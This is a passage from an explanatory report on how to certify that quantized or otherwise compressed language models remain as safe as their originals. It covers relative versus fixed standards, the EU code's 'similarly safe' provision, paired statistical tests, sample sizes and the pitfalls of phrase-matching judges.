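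BBQ scores did change for some of these models. After 4-bit AWQ, Llama-3.1-8B's bias score on ambiguous questions rose from 3.8 to 7.0, even though its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 63.1% to 64.8%. At 3 bits the bias score reached 13.0. But Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 2.2 to 1.6 after the same 4-bit treatment, and another method lowered Llama's score to 2.3. Ferrara's flat BBQ results therefore don't apply to every model, and compression doesn't always increase bias.

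Scores based on probabilities can even move in the opposite direction. The original Llama assigned the higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in 73.4% of sentence pairs, compared with 66.7% after 3-bit AWQ quantization, where 50% would mean no preference. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the model had become less certain rather than less biased, because they found that quantization had made both kinds of sentence less likely.

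Testing only in English can hide losses too. When Al Hakim and colleagues compressed Qwen-2.5-7B with GPTQ, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell by only 0.1 percentage points in English, but by 6.8 in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic. A certifier who had chosen to check this property, but only with English prompts, would have missed almost all of the damage.

An equivalence test could detect an increase in stereotyping that nobody had thought to list as a property to check, but only with suitable prompts in the languages people use. Ferrara recommends that safety evaluations include open-ended questions in several languages and record the exact precision of the model tested. A format's name does not give that precision. His "4-bit" version of Qwen used 5.2 bits per weight because some parts of the model stayed at higher precision. According to his paper, such labels overstate compression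 by 11 to 40%, though the article says they understate it by a factor of 3 to 14.

### What is still unknown about large models

None of the safety results in this section comes from a model with more than 31 billion parameters. Ferrara tested two models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, Marcuzzi and colleagues went up to 14 billion, and the other compression studies measured safety only in models of 8 billion or fewer. Von Rad and colleagues compressed models with up to 70 billion parameters, but measured only their reasoning and language modelling. Larger models generally lost less on those tests, but their safety may not hold up better, because performance didn't predict safety in the smaller models.

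These studies also don't establish how much safety a large model loses at a given distance from the original. To find out, someone would have to measure whole-answer distances and violation rates on the same harmful, harmless and open-ended prompts, for a large model and several compressed copies of it. Kadadekar also lists privacy leaks and attacks spread over several messages as harms that the 51-row study didn't test. Outside researchers could run these tests on large models with public weights. For models available only through a company's servers, the company would have to run them or give researchers access.

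## Should the standard be the original model or a fixed limit?

Chen and colleagues' repaired 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmful-answer rate of 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for the original. It would pass a test that allows an increase of two percentage points or one that sets a fixed limit of 5%, but it would fail a test that allows the rate to double at most. Programmers faced a similar choice of standards long before language models, whenever they had to decide whether a changed program was safe to release.

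### Comparing a program with its previous version

*Differential Assertion Checking* (Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues, 2013) uses a program's previous version as the standard for the new one. An assertion is a condition that must hold when the program reaches a certain line, for example that the program may read a given memory address. An ordinary checker searches for an input that makes an assertion fail, while differential assertion checking searches for one on which the old version passes and the new version fails. If no such input exists, the new version is correct relative to the old one.

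Lahiri and colleagues find equivalence too strong a standard, because most changes to a program alter what it does, including some that programmers describe as just reorganizing the code. Checking absolute correctness takes too much work, because the programmer has to spell out what counts as an error, what the program may assume about its inputs and what stays true on each pass through a loop. Without these details, the checker often produces a great many false alarms.

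Their opening example is StringCopy, a short C procedure that copies text from one block of memory to another, one character at a time. It should stop when it reaches the end of the text or has room left only for an end marker. The old version checks for the end of the text and then for room, and the new version reverses the order. The order matters because C skips the second check if the first one fails. If the size is zero, the old version reads a character from the source before it finds that there is no room, and the address it reads may be invalid. The new version never reads that character.

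To prove the new version safe on its own, a programmer would have to record the length of each block, state how the lengths relate to the size, rule out any overlap and describe how the copying position moves. Lahiri and colleagues avoid this by asserting before every memory access that the address is "valid", without defining the word. The checker then has to prove that the new version passes whenever the old one does, whatever "valid" means. This amounts to proving that the new version uses only addresses that the old one also uses, and the proof succeeds. If the versions swap roles, the checker finds the bug, which occurs when the size is zero and the source address is invalid.

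StringCopy also has a fault that the relative check can't find because both versions share it. Each finishes by writing an end marker to the destination, even if the size is zero and there is no room for it.

An undefined condition can also express equivalence. If the only assertion is that the final output is "valid", again without a definition, and both programs finish, the new version is relatively correct exactly when its output always equals the old version's. Equivalence is therefore relative correctness for every possible property at once. Total variation distance limits every violation rate by the same logic.

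Lahiri and colleagues tried the method on 127 versions of seven C programs, looking for one common memory error. An ordinary check gave warnings in 848 procedures, and the relative check gave warnings in 290. They confirmed two warnings as real errors caused by changes between versions. The shorter list is easier to work through, but some of the missing warnings may have pointed to real errors present in both versions.

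### When the same input can pass or fail

Some programs make arbitrary choices as they run, so one input can lead to several results. Lahiri and colleagues compare two definitions of an error for such programs:

- Under their own definition, called DAC, the new version has an error if there is an input on which the old version can pass and the new version can fail.
- Under DiffErr, a definition from earlier work on concurrent programs, the new version has an error only if there is an input on which the old version passes in every run and the new version can fail.

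Suppose the old program chooses arbitrarily between two options and fails on one of them, while the new program always fails. DAC counts this as an error, but DiffErr doesn't, because the old program could already fail. Lahiri and colleagues prefer DAC partly because ordinary program checkers can handle it, whereas no algorithm can decide DiffErr in general, even for programs without unlimited loops.

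Both definitions depend only on which results are possible, not on how likely they are. Neither works for a language model under unrestricted sampling, because every model can give both a safe and an unsafe answer to almost any prompt. Under DAC, nearly every prompt would count as an error, even if an evaluator compared the original with itself, while under DiffErr almost none would.

Lahiri and colleagues also describe removing the choices by treating them as part of the input and giving both programs the same sequence. An evaluator could similarly give two language models the same random numbers, or use greedy decoding. But once the models pick one different token, they continue from different texts, and a single pair of answers shows little about how often each model would break the property. A relative guarantee for language models therefore has to compare the rates at which they break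 it.

### Three relative guarantees

Let p(x) and q(x) be the violation rates of the original and compressed models on prompt x, and let P and Q be the averages of p(x) and q(x) over a set of prompts. A relative guarantee can take three forms.

| Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
| Per prompt: no prompt gets worse | q(x) ≤ p(x) for every prompt x |
| Average: the overall rate gets no worse, beyond a margin m | Q ≤ P + m |
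| Ratio: the overall rate stays within a multiple r of the original's | Q ≤ r × P |

Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful prompts to both models, with greedy decoding and one answer per prompt. The original gives 30 unsafe answers. The compressed model answers ten of those 30 prompts safely, but gives unsafe answers to ten others that the original refused. Both models have a violation rate of 3.0%, so the average guarantee holds even with a margin of zero, and the ratio guarantee holds with r = 1. The per-prompt guarantee fails on ten prompts. Churn, the share of prompts on which the two models receive different verdicts, is 2%. Kaya's 8-bit builds had higher churn, with almost no change in the overall violation rate.

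Ten repairs may not make up for ten new failures. The repairs might be on requests for song lyrics and the new failures on requests for help with poisoning somebody. The new failures may also affect different users than the repairs do. If 100 of the 1,000 prompts are in Korean, and all ten new failures are in Korean while all ten repairs are in English, the violation rate in Korean rises by ten percentage points. The per-prompt guarantee rules this out, because if no prompt's rate rises, neither does the average over any mix of those prompts. The average guarantee applies only to the mix the evaluator tested.

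However, the original model would often fail the per-prompt guarantee if an evaluator compared it with itself. Larsen found that some prompts change label between runs of an unchanged model, even with greedy decoding. Sampling many answers per prompt gives an estimated rate instead of a single verdict, but with 1,000 prompts, at least a few estimates will rise by chance. A more workable approach is to apply the average guarantee separately to each language and type of harm, report the churn, and have somebody read every newly unsafe answer.

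Statisticians already have a test for the average guarantee. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) describe noninferiority testing, which checks whether a candidate model is worse than a reference model by more than a margin fixed in advance. They recommend it when the replacement model has other advantages, such as lower cost, the usual reason for compression. For a fixed limit, they describe superiority testing, which compares a single model's score with that limit.

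### Where a margin of two points fails

The three standards can disagree in several ways, as these invented violation rates show.

| Original | Compressed | At most 2 points worse | At most twice the original's rate | At most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 2.5% | 4.8% | Fail | Pass | Pass |

In the first row, the compressed model gives an unsafe answer about one time in five, and nearly all of this comes from the original model rather than from compression. The compressed model meets a "no worse than the original" standard, but meeting it does not protect users from these unsafe answers.

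Setting a limit for the original as well solves this. If the original's rate is at most 3% and the compressed model's is at most two percentage points higher, the compressed model's rate can't exceed 5%. This combination is stricter than necessary, since it would reject a compressed model at 4% if the original were also at 4%. In that case, the evaluator can test the compressed model directly against the 5% limit.

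In the second row, compression raises the violation rate by only 1.8 percentage points, from 0.1% to 1.9%, but that makes it 19 times as high. Given a million harmful requests, the compressed model would produce about 19,000 unsafe answers, compared with 1,000 from the original. The same margin is much larger relative to a rate of 0.1% than to a rate of 20%.

A ratio margin solves this problem, but it is too generous to bad originals. A ratio of two would let a rate of 20% rise to 40%. The evaluator can instead require both conditions:

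Q ≤ P + 0.02 and Q ≤ 2 × P

The ratio and the two-point margin set the same limit when the original's rate is 2%. When both apply, the ratio is the stricter limit below that rate, so an original rate of 0.1% limits the compressed model to 0.2%. The margin is stricter above it, so an original rate of 20% limits the compressed model to 22%.

A limit on the ratio between the two models' violation rates becomes impractical when the original almost never breaks the property. If the original's true rate is zero, a single violation by the compressed model exceeds any multiple of it. If the original had no violations in the test, but its true rate may not be zero, the evaluator doesn't know what rate to multiply. One solution is to accept any rate below a small fixed threshold, such as 0.05%, whatever the ratio. Distinguishing rates this low also takes far more prompts than testing for a two-point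 margin.

Another weakness is that small increases can add up over several releases if each version is tested against the one before it. Suppose a developer starts with an original whose violation rate is 1%, then releases 8-bit, 4-bit, pruned and distilled versions in turn. With a margin of two percentage points, their rates could be 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. Every version passes its test, yet the last is eight points worse than the original. A ratio margin alone doesn't prevent this either, because if each version can double the previous rate, four releases can multiply it by 16.

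To stop the drift, the developer can compare every version with the same reference model. All four versions would then have to stay at or below 3%. The developer has to keep the reference model and the software that runs it, and retest that model whenever the prompts or the judge change, because scores from older tests aren't comparable. A fixed limit of 5% would also have stopped the series, but only at the third version.

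### What speaks against a fixed limit

A fixed limit prevents inherited faults and unlimited drift, and testing it requires only the compressed model. But it allows a very safe model to become much worse. With a limit of 5%, a model whose violation rate rose from 0.1% to 4.9% after compression would still pass.

The result also depends heavily on the prompts and sampling settings. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat would easily pass a 5% limit under ordinary settings but fail it, at 25.1%, under settings chosen to weaken its refusals. A limit therefore means little unless the evaluator also fixes the prompts, the settings and the judge. Hong and colleagues warn that a comparison with a fixed level is hard to interpret if the level and the test data don't match the population of interest.

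A relative test is less sensitive to these choices because both models answer the same prompts, and a difficult set usually raises both violation rates. The choice of prompts still matters, since a set so easy that both models refuse everything would show no difference between them. The judge's errors can also partly cancel out. Suppose a judge catches every unsafe answer but also labels 3% of safe answers unsafe. A model with a true violation rate of 3% would then appear to have a rate of about 5.9% and fail a 5% limit. In a relative test, the judge would inflate the original model's rate by about as much, if it mislabels safe answers equally often for both models.

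There is also no obvious place to set the limit. An operator could start from the number of harmful answers it could accept. If a service receives ten million requests a day and one in 10,000 asks for help breaking into an account, it gets 1,000 such requests a day. At a limit of 5%, up to 50 of them would get help. If the operator could accept only one a day, the limit would have to be 0.1%. Help with a weapon would call for a far lower limit than rude language. Somebody who publishes a compressed model for download can't do this calculation, because they don't know how many people will use it or for what.

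Choosing a margin also requires judgement. Hong and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the field to choose one small enough that any difference below it has no practical importance. An evaluator can at least compare a proposed margin with how much the original model's rate varies between runs.

A fixed limit can also block an improvement. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original, but both would fail any sensible limit. If the original will stay in use, rejecting the copy leaves people with the model that complies more often. The stronger argument for rejecting the copy is that the original shouldn't be in use either.

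The most practical argument for a relative standard is that evaluators can reuse evidence. Some safety tests are slow and expensive, such as studies that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. A developer may be able to run such a study once for the original model, but not for every compressed version. If a cheaper comparison showed that a compressed version was no more dangerous than the original, the developer could rely on the earlier study.

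### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the European Union

The European Union applies this reasoning in its code of practice for the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say the Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code is a voluntary way to show compliance, and its safety chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. The signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not Meta or Alibaba, which make the Llama and Qwen models used in many compression studies.

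*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) combines an absolute standard with a relative one. A signatory may put a model on the market only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. This requirement is absolute, but the code sets no common numerical limit, and each developer defines and justifies its own criteria.

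The relative standard applies to one risk at a time, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model can be a "safe reference model" for that risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer put it on the market before the publication of the chapter in July 2025, or has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, which oversees these rules.
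- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safety measures.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

Another model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than the reference if it meets three further conditions:

- After looking for risks, the developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
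- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, it scores no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- There is no known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has increased.

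Developers also have to allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

The developer of a model with this status doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations of that risk, give outside evaluators free access after release, or publish a summary of its report. If the status covers every risk the developer identified, the developer also doesn't have to update the report every six months. If the reference model later loses its own status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

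The new model's own risks must still be acceptable under these exemptions, so in principle the code doesn't excuse inherited faults. But a model that was on the market before July 2025 can become a reference without a full assessment, which makes such faults easier to miss. Drift is also possible, because the two provisions don't prevent a similarly safe model from becoming the next reference once it has its own assessment and report.

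Neither provision mentions compression. Under the code's glossary, a model can have many versions, but "model" means a single version in these comparisons. A developer could therefore apparently use its original model as the reference and claim similarly safe status for its quantized version.

The benchmark condition would do little to stop a compressed version that had lost its refusals, because it is best suited to tests of dangerous capabilities. Lower scores on those tests mean less risk, and compression tends to lower them. Lost refusals matter more for the condition about known differences, which covers tendencies and safety measures. A developer that hadn't tested refusals might claim to know of no difference, but it would know that it had rounded the weights. Several studies have found that rounding can weaken refusals, so the developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have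 foreseen a greater risk.

The code by Samwald and colleagues could also affect companies that quantize a model they already host. A developer must update its report if a change materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before customers receive the changed model.

Outsiders who compress a model have far fewer duties than its developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that a developer's own later changes always belong to the same model, while anyone else who modifies it becomes responsible as a provider only in exceptional cases. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, that is over 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A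 quantization method might choose its rounding by running 512 samples of 2,000 tokens through the model. With 400 billion parameters, this takes roughly 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the amount that would make the outsider a provider.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's power to impose fines for breaches of these obligations began on 2 August 2026. Under the guidelines, a person who quantizes a published model with a single command and uploads the result doesn't become a provider, so has no duty under these rules to check whether the copy still refuses harmful requests.

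## How many prompts does the evidence need?

An evaluator who has chosen a margin or a fixed limit still has to show that the compressed model meets it. A margin of two percentage points is hard to test with 50 prompts, because one changed verdict moves the violation rate by two points. For a comparison with the original model, the number of prompts needed depends mainly on how often the two models receive different verdicts, which their overall violation rates don't show.

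### Counting changed verdicts

As an example with invented counts, suppose an evaluator sends the same 300 harmful requests to both models, takes one answer per request from each, and labels every answer as refusing or complying.

| | Compressed model refuses | Compressed model complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 279 | 12 | 291 |
| Original complies | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 282 | 18 | 300 |

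The violation rate rises from 3% (9 of 300) to 6% (18 of 300), a net change of (12 − 3)/300, or three percentage points. Churn is (12 + 3)/300, or 5%. Churn can't exceed the sum of the two violation rates, because wherever the verdicts differ, one of the models must have broken the property. The evaluator therefore knows an upper limit on churn before running the comparison.

The counts are only as reliable as the labels. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports a case in which a different rule for extracting the final answer raised a model's score on school maths problems from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the model's text was exactly the same.

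*Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) proposed counting the answers that change from right to wrong, or wrong to right, when a model is compressed, and called these changes flips. Correctness agreement is a related measure, the share of questions that both models answer correctly. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two models each score 60%, their correctness agreement can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Vicuna-7B and a 6-bit copy both scored 52% on a test of pronoun resolution, but they were both right on only 29.4% of the questions, so about 45% of the answers flipped. Each question has two possible answers, so a score of 52% is close to guessing, and guesses change easily.

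Correctness agreement is hard to interpret without the two models' accuracy scores, because it falls when both models get a question wrong as well as when only one does. Rababah and colleagues treat an agreement of 68.2% as a flip rate of 31.8%, but the accuracies they report for that case, 80.8% and 71.0%, imply a flip rate of about 15% (0.808 + 0.710 − 2 × 0.682).

Churn alone doesn't show whether a model has become worse. Kübler and colleagues tested two 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B on about 25,000 questions. One had 8.7% churn, and its accuracy rose by 0.04 points. The other had 9.0% churn, and its accuracy fell by 0.79 points. A rule that rejected every version with churn above 5% would have rejected both.

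### Worse, no worse, or equivalent

To find out whether the compressed model is worse, Kübler and colleagues use an exact one-sided version of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the prompts on which the verdicts differ. If compression had made no difference to the overall refusal rate, a changed verdict would be as likely to be a gained refusal as a lost one, like the toss of a coin. The example has 15 changes, of which 12 are losses. The probability of 12 or more heads in 15 tosses is

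p = (455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2¹⁵ = 576 / 32,768 ≈ 0.018

This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evaluator can conclude that the compressed model refuses less often. The 285 prompts with unchanged verdicts don't affect the result. With only four changed verdicts, p could not fall below 0.05, because even four losses and no gains give p = 1/16, or about 0.06.

A high p-value doesn't show that the model is safe. Suppose another evaluator uses 40 prompts and finds two lost refusals and one gained. The p-value is 0.5, but the data are also compatible with a true worsening of almost ten points. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns psychologists not to conclude from such a result that there is no effect.

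Non-inferiority testing instead starts by assuming a worsening of at least the margin. The evaluator first estimates the standard error of the net change over n prompts:

standard error = √((churn − net change²) / n) = √((0.05 − 0.03²) / 300) ≈ 0.0128

The 95% upper bound on the worsening is the net change plus 1.645 standard errors, or 3.0 + 2.1 = 5.1 percentage points. The compressed model therefore passes if the margin is set at six points but fails if it is set at five.

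An evaluator who wants to show that the refusal rate has changed by less than the margin in either direction needs two one-sided tests (TOST). One rules out a worsening as large as the margin, and the other rules out an equally large improvement. The model passes both if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin on both sides. In the example the interval runs from 0.9 to 5.1 points, so the model also passes with a margin of six points. Researchers commonly use this procedure to show that two formulations of a drug are equivalent.

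The same model has now passed an equivalence test and been found significantly worse. These results are compatible. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* notes that both kinds of test can reject their null hypotheses on the same data. The refusal rate has probably fallen, but by less than six percentage points. Whether six points is acceptable depends on how the evaluator justified the margin.

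The two margin tests can give different results when a model improves. If a compressed model lost 3 refusals and gained 40 on a set of 300 harmful prompts, it would easily pass a non-inferiority test and fail an equivalence test with a margin of six points. The non-inferiority test is the right one for the claim that the compressed model is no less safe, though such a large gain would be a reason to check for over-refusal.

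### What published claims rest on

Singh gathered question-by-question results that others had published for compressed models and their originals. The models ranged from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The results measure accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, not safety, so they show how often answers can switch between right and wrong while the overall score stays stable, but not how often refusals change.

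The collection covers 1,707 combinations of a model pair and a task. Median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net change of 2.2 points. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 combinations, but some verdicts changed in 128 of those. The most extreme case was a set of 198 geography questions, on which 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

Median churn was lower in newer compressed models, at 4.8% for one company's quantized versions of Llama-3.1 compared with 13.7% for volunteers' versions of older models. But the net change was smaller by the same factor, so churn was still about five times the net change. With a margin of two points, 17% of the newer results passed an equivalence test and 6% showed a significant difference. The other 78% had too little data for either conclusion.

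Singh also searched research papers on compression methods, official model descriptions and software documentation for claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, or nearly so, and found 16 eligible claims. None had a numerical margin that the developers had set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a measured result. None of the sources released question-by-question results for the tasks behind its claim, so outsiders cannot draw up the paired table. Three sources did release such results for other tasks.

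Developers gave too little information about five of the 16 claims for Singh to judge whether the test was large enough. By Singh's calculation, ten of the other 11 claims were based on enough questions for a margin of two points, assuming typical churn. But the developers hadn't said what difference they would accept or published the data needed to check it. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and 16 sources are too few to describe the whole field.

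In a separate experiment, Singh tested whether comparisons between compression methods are stable across random draws of calibration text. Singh compressed four models to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, using five draws from the same collection and giving both methods the same text in each draw. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the method with the higher accuracy depended on the draw. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, AWQ was ahead in four draws, by as much as 4.7 points, and GPTQ was ahead by 1.8 points in the fifth.

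Three of the five reversals were on a set of only 1,000 maths problems, where the average gap between the methods was mostly too small to measure reliably. Averages over all five draws were also more stable than single draws. Nobody has shown that refusals vary this much with the calibration text, but until somebody checks, a safety result for one compressed file shouldn't be applied to another file made by the same method.

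### A formula for the number of prompts

If the two models' true violation rates are equal, the standard error of the net change is √(churn/n). To pass a non-inferiority test, the measured worsening has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin. Random variation will sometimes push it above that point even if the true worsening is zero. For an 80% chance of passing, the margin has to be another 0.842 standard errors away, so it must equal 2.487 standard errors in total. Solving for n gives Singh's formula, where m is the margin:

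n = churn × ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)² ≈ 6.18 × churn / m²

At 5% churn, 520 prompts support a margin of about 2.4 percentage points, and 100 prompts support a margin of about 5.6 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

Singh presents this as the formula for two one-sided tests, but it appears to suit only a single one-sided test. In an equivalence test, a model with no true change can fail in either direction. If each direction has a 20% chance of causing a failure, the model passes only about 60% of the time, not 80%. To reduce the total risk of failure to 20%, the evaluator must limit it to 10% in each direction, which replaces 0.842 with 1.282 and requires about 1.39 times as many prompts. Singh's appendix explains why the 5% risk of wrongly passing a model isn't divided between the two tests, but it doesn't mention dividing the risk of wrongly failing one. The equivalence-test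 formula in a neuroscience paper, *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, does divide the risk of wrongly failing.

The correction makes little difference to Singh's audit. The ten claims that had enough questions still do. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced GPTQ, used 1,838 questions. Singh found that whether this was enough depended on the churn assumed. Under the corrected formula, it is too few across the middle half of the churn values Singh considered, where at least 1,889 questions are needed.

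The table gives the approximate number of independent prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing if the true violation rates are equal.

| Churn | Margin | Non-inferiority test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 point | 1,240 | 1,710 |
| 2% | 2 points | 310 | 430 |
| 5% | 1 point | 3,090 | 4,280 |
| 5% | 2 points | 770 | 1,070 |
| 10% | 1 point | 6,180 | 8,560 |
| 10% | 2 points | 1,550 | 2,140 |

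These figures are minimums, because compression may have made the model slightly worse. If the model is truly one point worse and the margin is two points, only one point separates the true difference from the margin. At 5% churn, the test then needs about 3,090 prompts instead of 770.

The evaluator also has to estimate churn in advance. Kaya's 8-bit builds changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts, and the high end of that range requires more than three times as many prompts as the low end. A small trial on separate prompts gives a better estimate for the models being tested. Prompt difficulty affects the number needed only by changing churn. In Singh's collection, the median requirement for a two-point margin was 749 questions on GPQA, a very hard science test, and 2,164 on the easier MMLU, because compression changed fewer verdicts on GPQA.

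Kübler and colleagues suggest saving time by removing questions whose verdicts are unlikely to change. They ran the original Llama-3.1-8B ten times on 12,032 questions, with some randomness in how it generated answers, and dropped the questions it always or never answered correctly. This removed almost half of the questions but kept 1,662 of the 1,864 whose verdicts changed in one quantized version.

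The shortcut is risky for refusals because it would drop every prompt that the original model always refuses, and losing a refusal on one of those may be the most alarming change. The evaluator would also need to adjust the margin. If the results on half of the prompts never change and the evaluator removes those prompts, the net change is twice as large on the remaining prompts as on the full set, so a margin of two points becomes four.

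### Testing against a fixed limit

If the compressed model's true violation rate is v, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent prompts is (1 − v)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no violations in 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, and a single violation raises it to about 0.9%. Reaching a bound of 5% takes 59 prompts without a violation, and reaching 0.1% takes 2,995. Reaching one in a million takes about three million, so direct testing is impractical for the rarest harms.

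A model with six violations in 300 prompts has a measured rate of 2%, which is within the limit, but the upper bound on its true rate is 3.9%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%, the evaluator can accept at most one violation in 300 prompts. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass that test only about one time in five, so the evaluator would need many more prompts to avoid rejecting good models.

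The zero-violation bound also helps with relative guarantees when no verdicts change. The standard error formula then gives zero, as if the models had been proved identical. But if both models refused all 520 prompts, the worsening could still be up to about 0.6 percentage points.

### Repeated answers and related prompts

These calculations assume that every prompt provides independent evidence. Evaluators often collect several answers to each prompt, and those answers may not be independent.

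Sampling alone produces churn. Suppose an original model and an exact copy each give unsafe answers 10% of the time to every prompt. With one answer from each, the verdicts on their answers will differ on 18% of prompts (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and a margin of two points requires about 2,780 prompts. The evaluator can instead take ten answers per prompt from each model and compare the shares that are unsafe. The formula then uses the variance of the difference on each prompt in place of churn. This lowers the value from 0.18 to 0.018, so about 280 prompts are enough. Singh describes this extension to scores other than right or wrong but hasn't tested it. The total number of answers stays about the same, but writing 280 good prompts is much easier than writing 2,780.

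Repeating a prompt doesn't help if each model always receives the same verdict on it. Suppose an evaluator takes ten answers to each of 52 prompts and finds no violations in the 520 answers. The average violation rate on those prompts is then below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. But users will send other prompts. If verdicts depend entirely on the prompt, the evaluator has only 52 independent observations, and the bound for similar prompts is 5.6%.

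Related prompts cause the same problem. Suppose the 300 prompts in the first example were 100 requests, each worded three ways. The 12 lost refusals could then come from four requests and the three gains from one. Counting by request raises the p-value from 0.018 to 0.19, which is only weak evidence of damage.

Hong and colleagues deal with this by grouping related items into clusters. For a comparison of refusals, the calculation goes as follows:

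1. Score each prompt +1 for a lost refusal, −1 for a gained one and 0 for no change.
2. Subtract the average score from every score.
3. Add up the results within each cluster.
4. Square the cluster totals, add them up, take the square root and divide by the number of prompts.

The resulting standard error is valid however strongly the prompts within a cluster are related. In the example, it rises from 1.3 to 2.2 points, which raises the upper bound on the worsening from 5.1 to 6.6 points. The model would now fail with a margin of six points. The method assumes that the clusters are independent and that none is much larger than the rest. It also needs many clusters, so it wouldn't be reliable for, say, six languages with a hundred prompts each.

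### Several properties, several copies

A certificate usually covers more than one property. Requiring a compressed model to pass a separate test for each doesn't increase the risk of wrongly certifying it. Suppose the model exceeds the margin only on over-refusal. It has at most a 5% chance of passing the over-refusal test, so its chance of passing all the tests can't be higher than 5%.

Good models fail more often when they must pass every test. If a model with no true change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it passes all five only 33% of the time. To restore an 80% chance overall, each test needs about 1.8 times as many prompts.

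Testing several properties for losses makes a false alarm more likely. An evaluator who runs five independent McNemar tests and reports a loss whenever any p-value is below 0.05 will raise a false alarm about 23% of the time when the model has no losses. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.01. At that threshold, the 12 lost and three gained refusals (p = 0.018) would no longer be significant. Similarly, an evaluator who wants 95% confidence in the zero-violation bounds for five properties at once has to use 99% for each, which raises the bound for 520 prompts from 0.57% to 0.88%.

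Kübler and colleagues combine results from several benchmarks in three ways. They pool all the changes into one table, test whether the largest drop on any benchmark is bigger than chance would produce, and merge the separate p-values with Fisher's method. Pooling works best when compression has slightly damaged every task, and the largest-drop test when it has damaged only one. For one version of Llama-3.1-8B with 8-bit weights, the pooled test gave p = 0.21 and the largest-drop test gave p = 0.014. An evaluator could use both tests to check whether compression has reduced refusals in one of many languages. Kübler and colleagues report a problem if any of the three p-values is below 0.05, so their risk of a false alarm can be as high as 15%.

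Trying several compressed copies also weakens the evidence. Suppose a developer makes 20 copies with different calibration text, tests each one and releases any that passes. If all 20 are worse than the original by exactly the margin, each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 64% if the results are independent. The developer can avoid this by using one set of prompts to choose a copy and a fresh set to certify it.

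## Can a learned judge decide that two differently worded answers are equally safe?

A limit on the distance between two output distributions covers every definition of harm, so it needs no judge, but tests that count violations need one to label each answer. People can't read every answer when a test covers several properties in several languages, so evaluators use learned judges. A judge's labels can support a comparison if the evaluator knows how often the judge is wrong about each model's answers. Otherwise, a compressed model can appear safer because its wording makes the judge miss more violations.

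### Why phrase matching fails

The simplest way to label refusals is to search each answer for phrases such as "I can't". This works well when a model always refuses in the same words. In one public set of answers that Kadadekar examined, Llama-2-7B refused 79 of 100 requests and began every refusal with "I cannot fulfill your request", so searching for that phrase would find them all.

Compression can break up such patterns. In Kadadekar's study, the copies that lost the most refusals tended to write longer and more varied refusals. For a 4-bit Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B, phrase matching and a judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart, even though the judge found almost no loss of refusals in any Q4_K_M copy.

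Measurement error cancels out in a comparison only if it is the same size for both models. If a phrase list used to detect refusals misses 2% of the original model's refusals and 10% of the compressed model's, the violation rate appears to rise by eight percentage points even if both models refuse every request.

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, checked a phrase matcher by hand. They sent 218 harmful requests to an uncompressed Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. The matcher found no refusal in six answers, a violation rate of 2.8%. Four of the six were refusals in unexpected wording, and one was a real failure. The paper gives the true rate as 1 in 218, or 0.46%, without explaining the sixth answer. It also doesn't describe any check of the 212 answers that the matcher counted as refusals. If three of those refused and then complied, the true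 rate would be four times the reported one.

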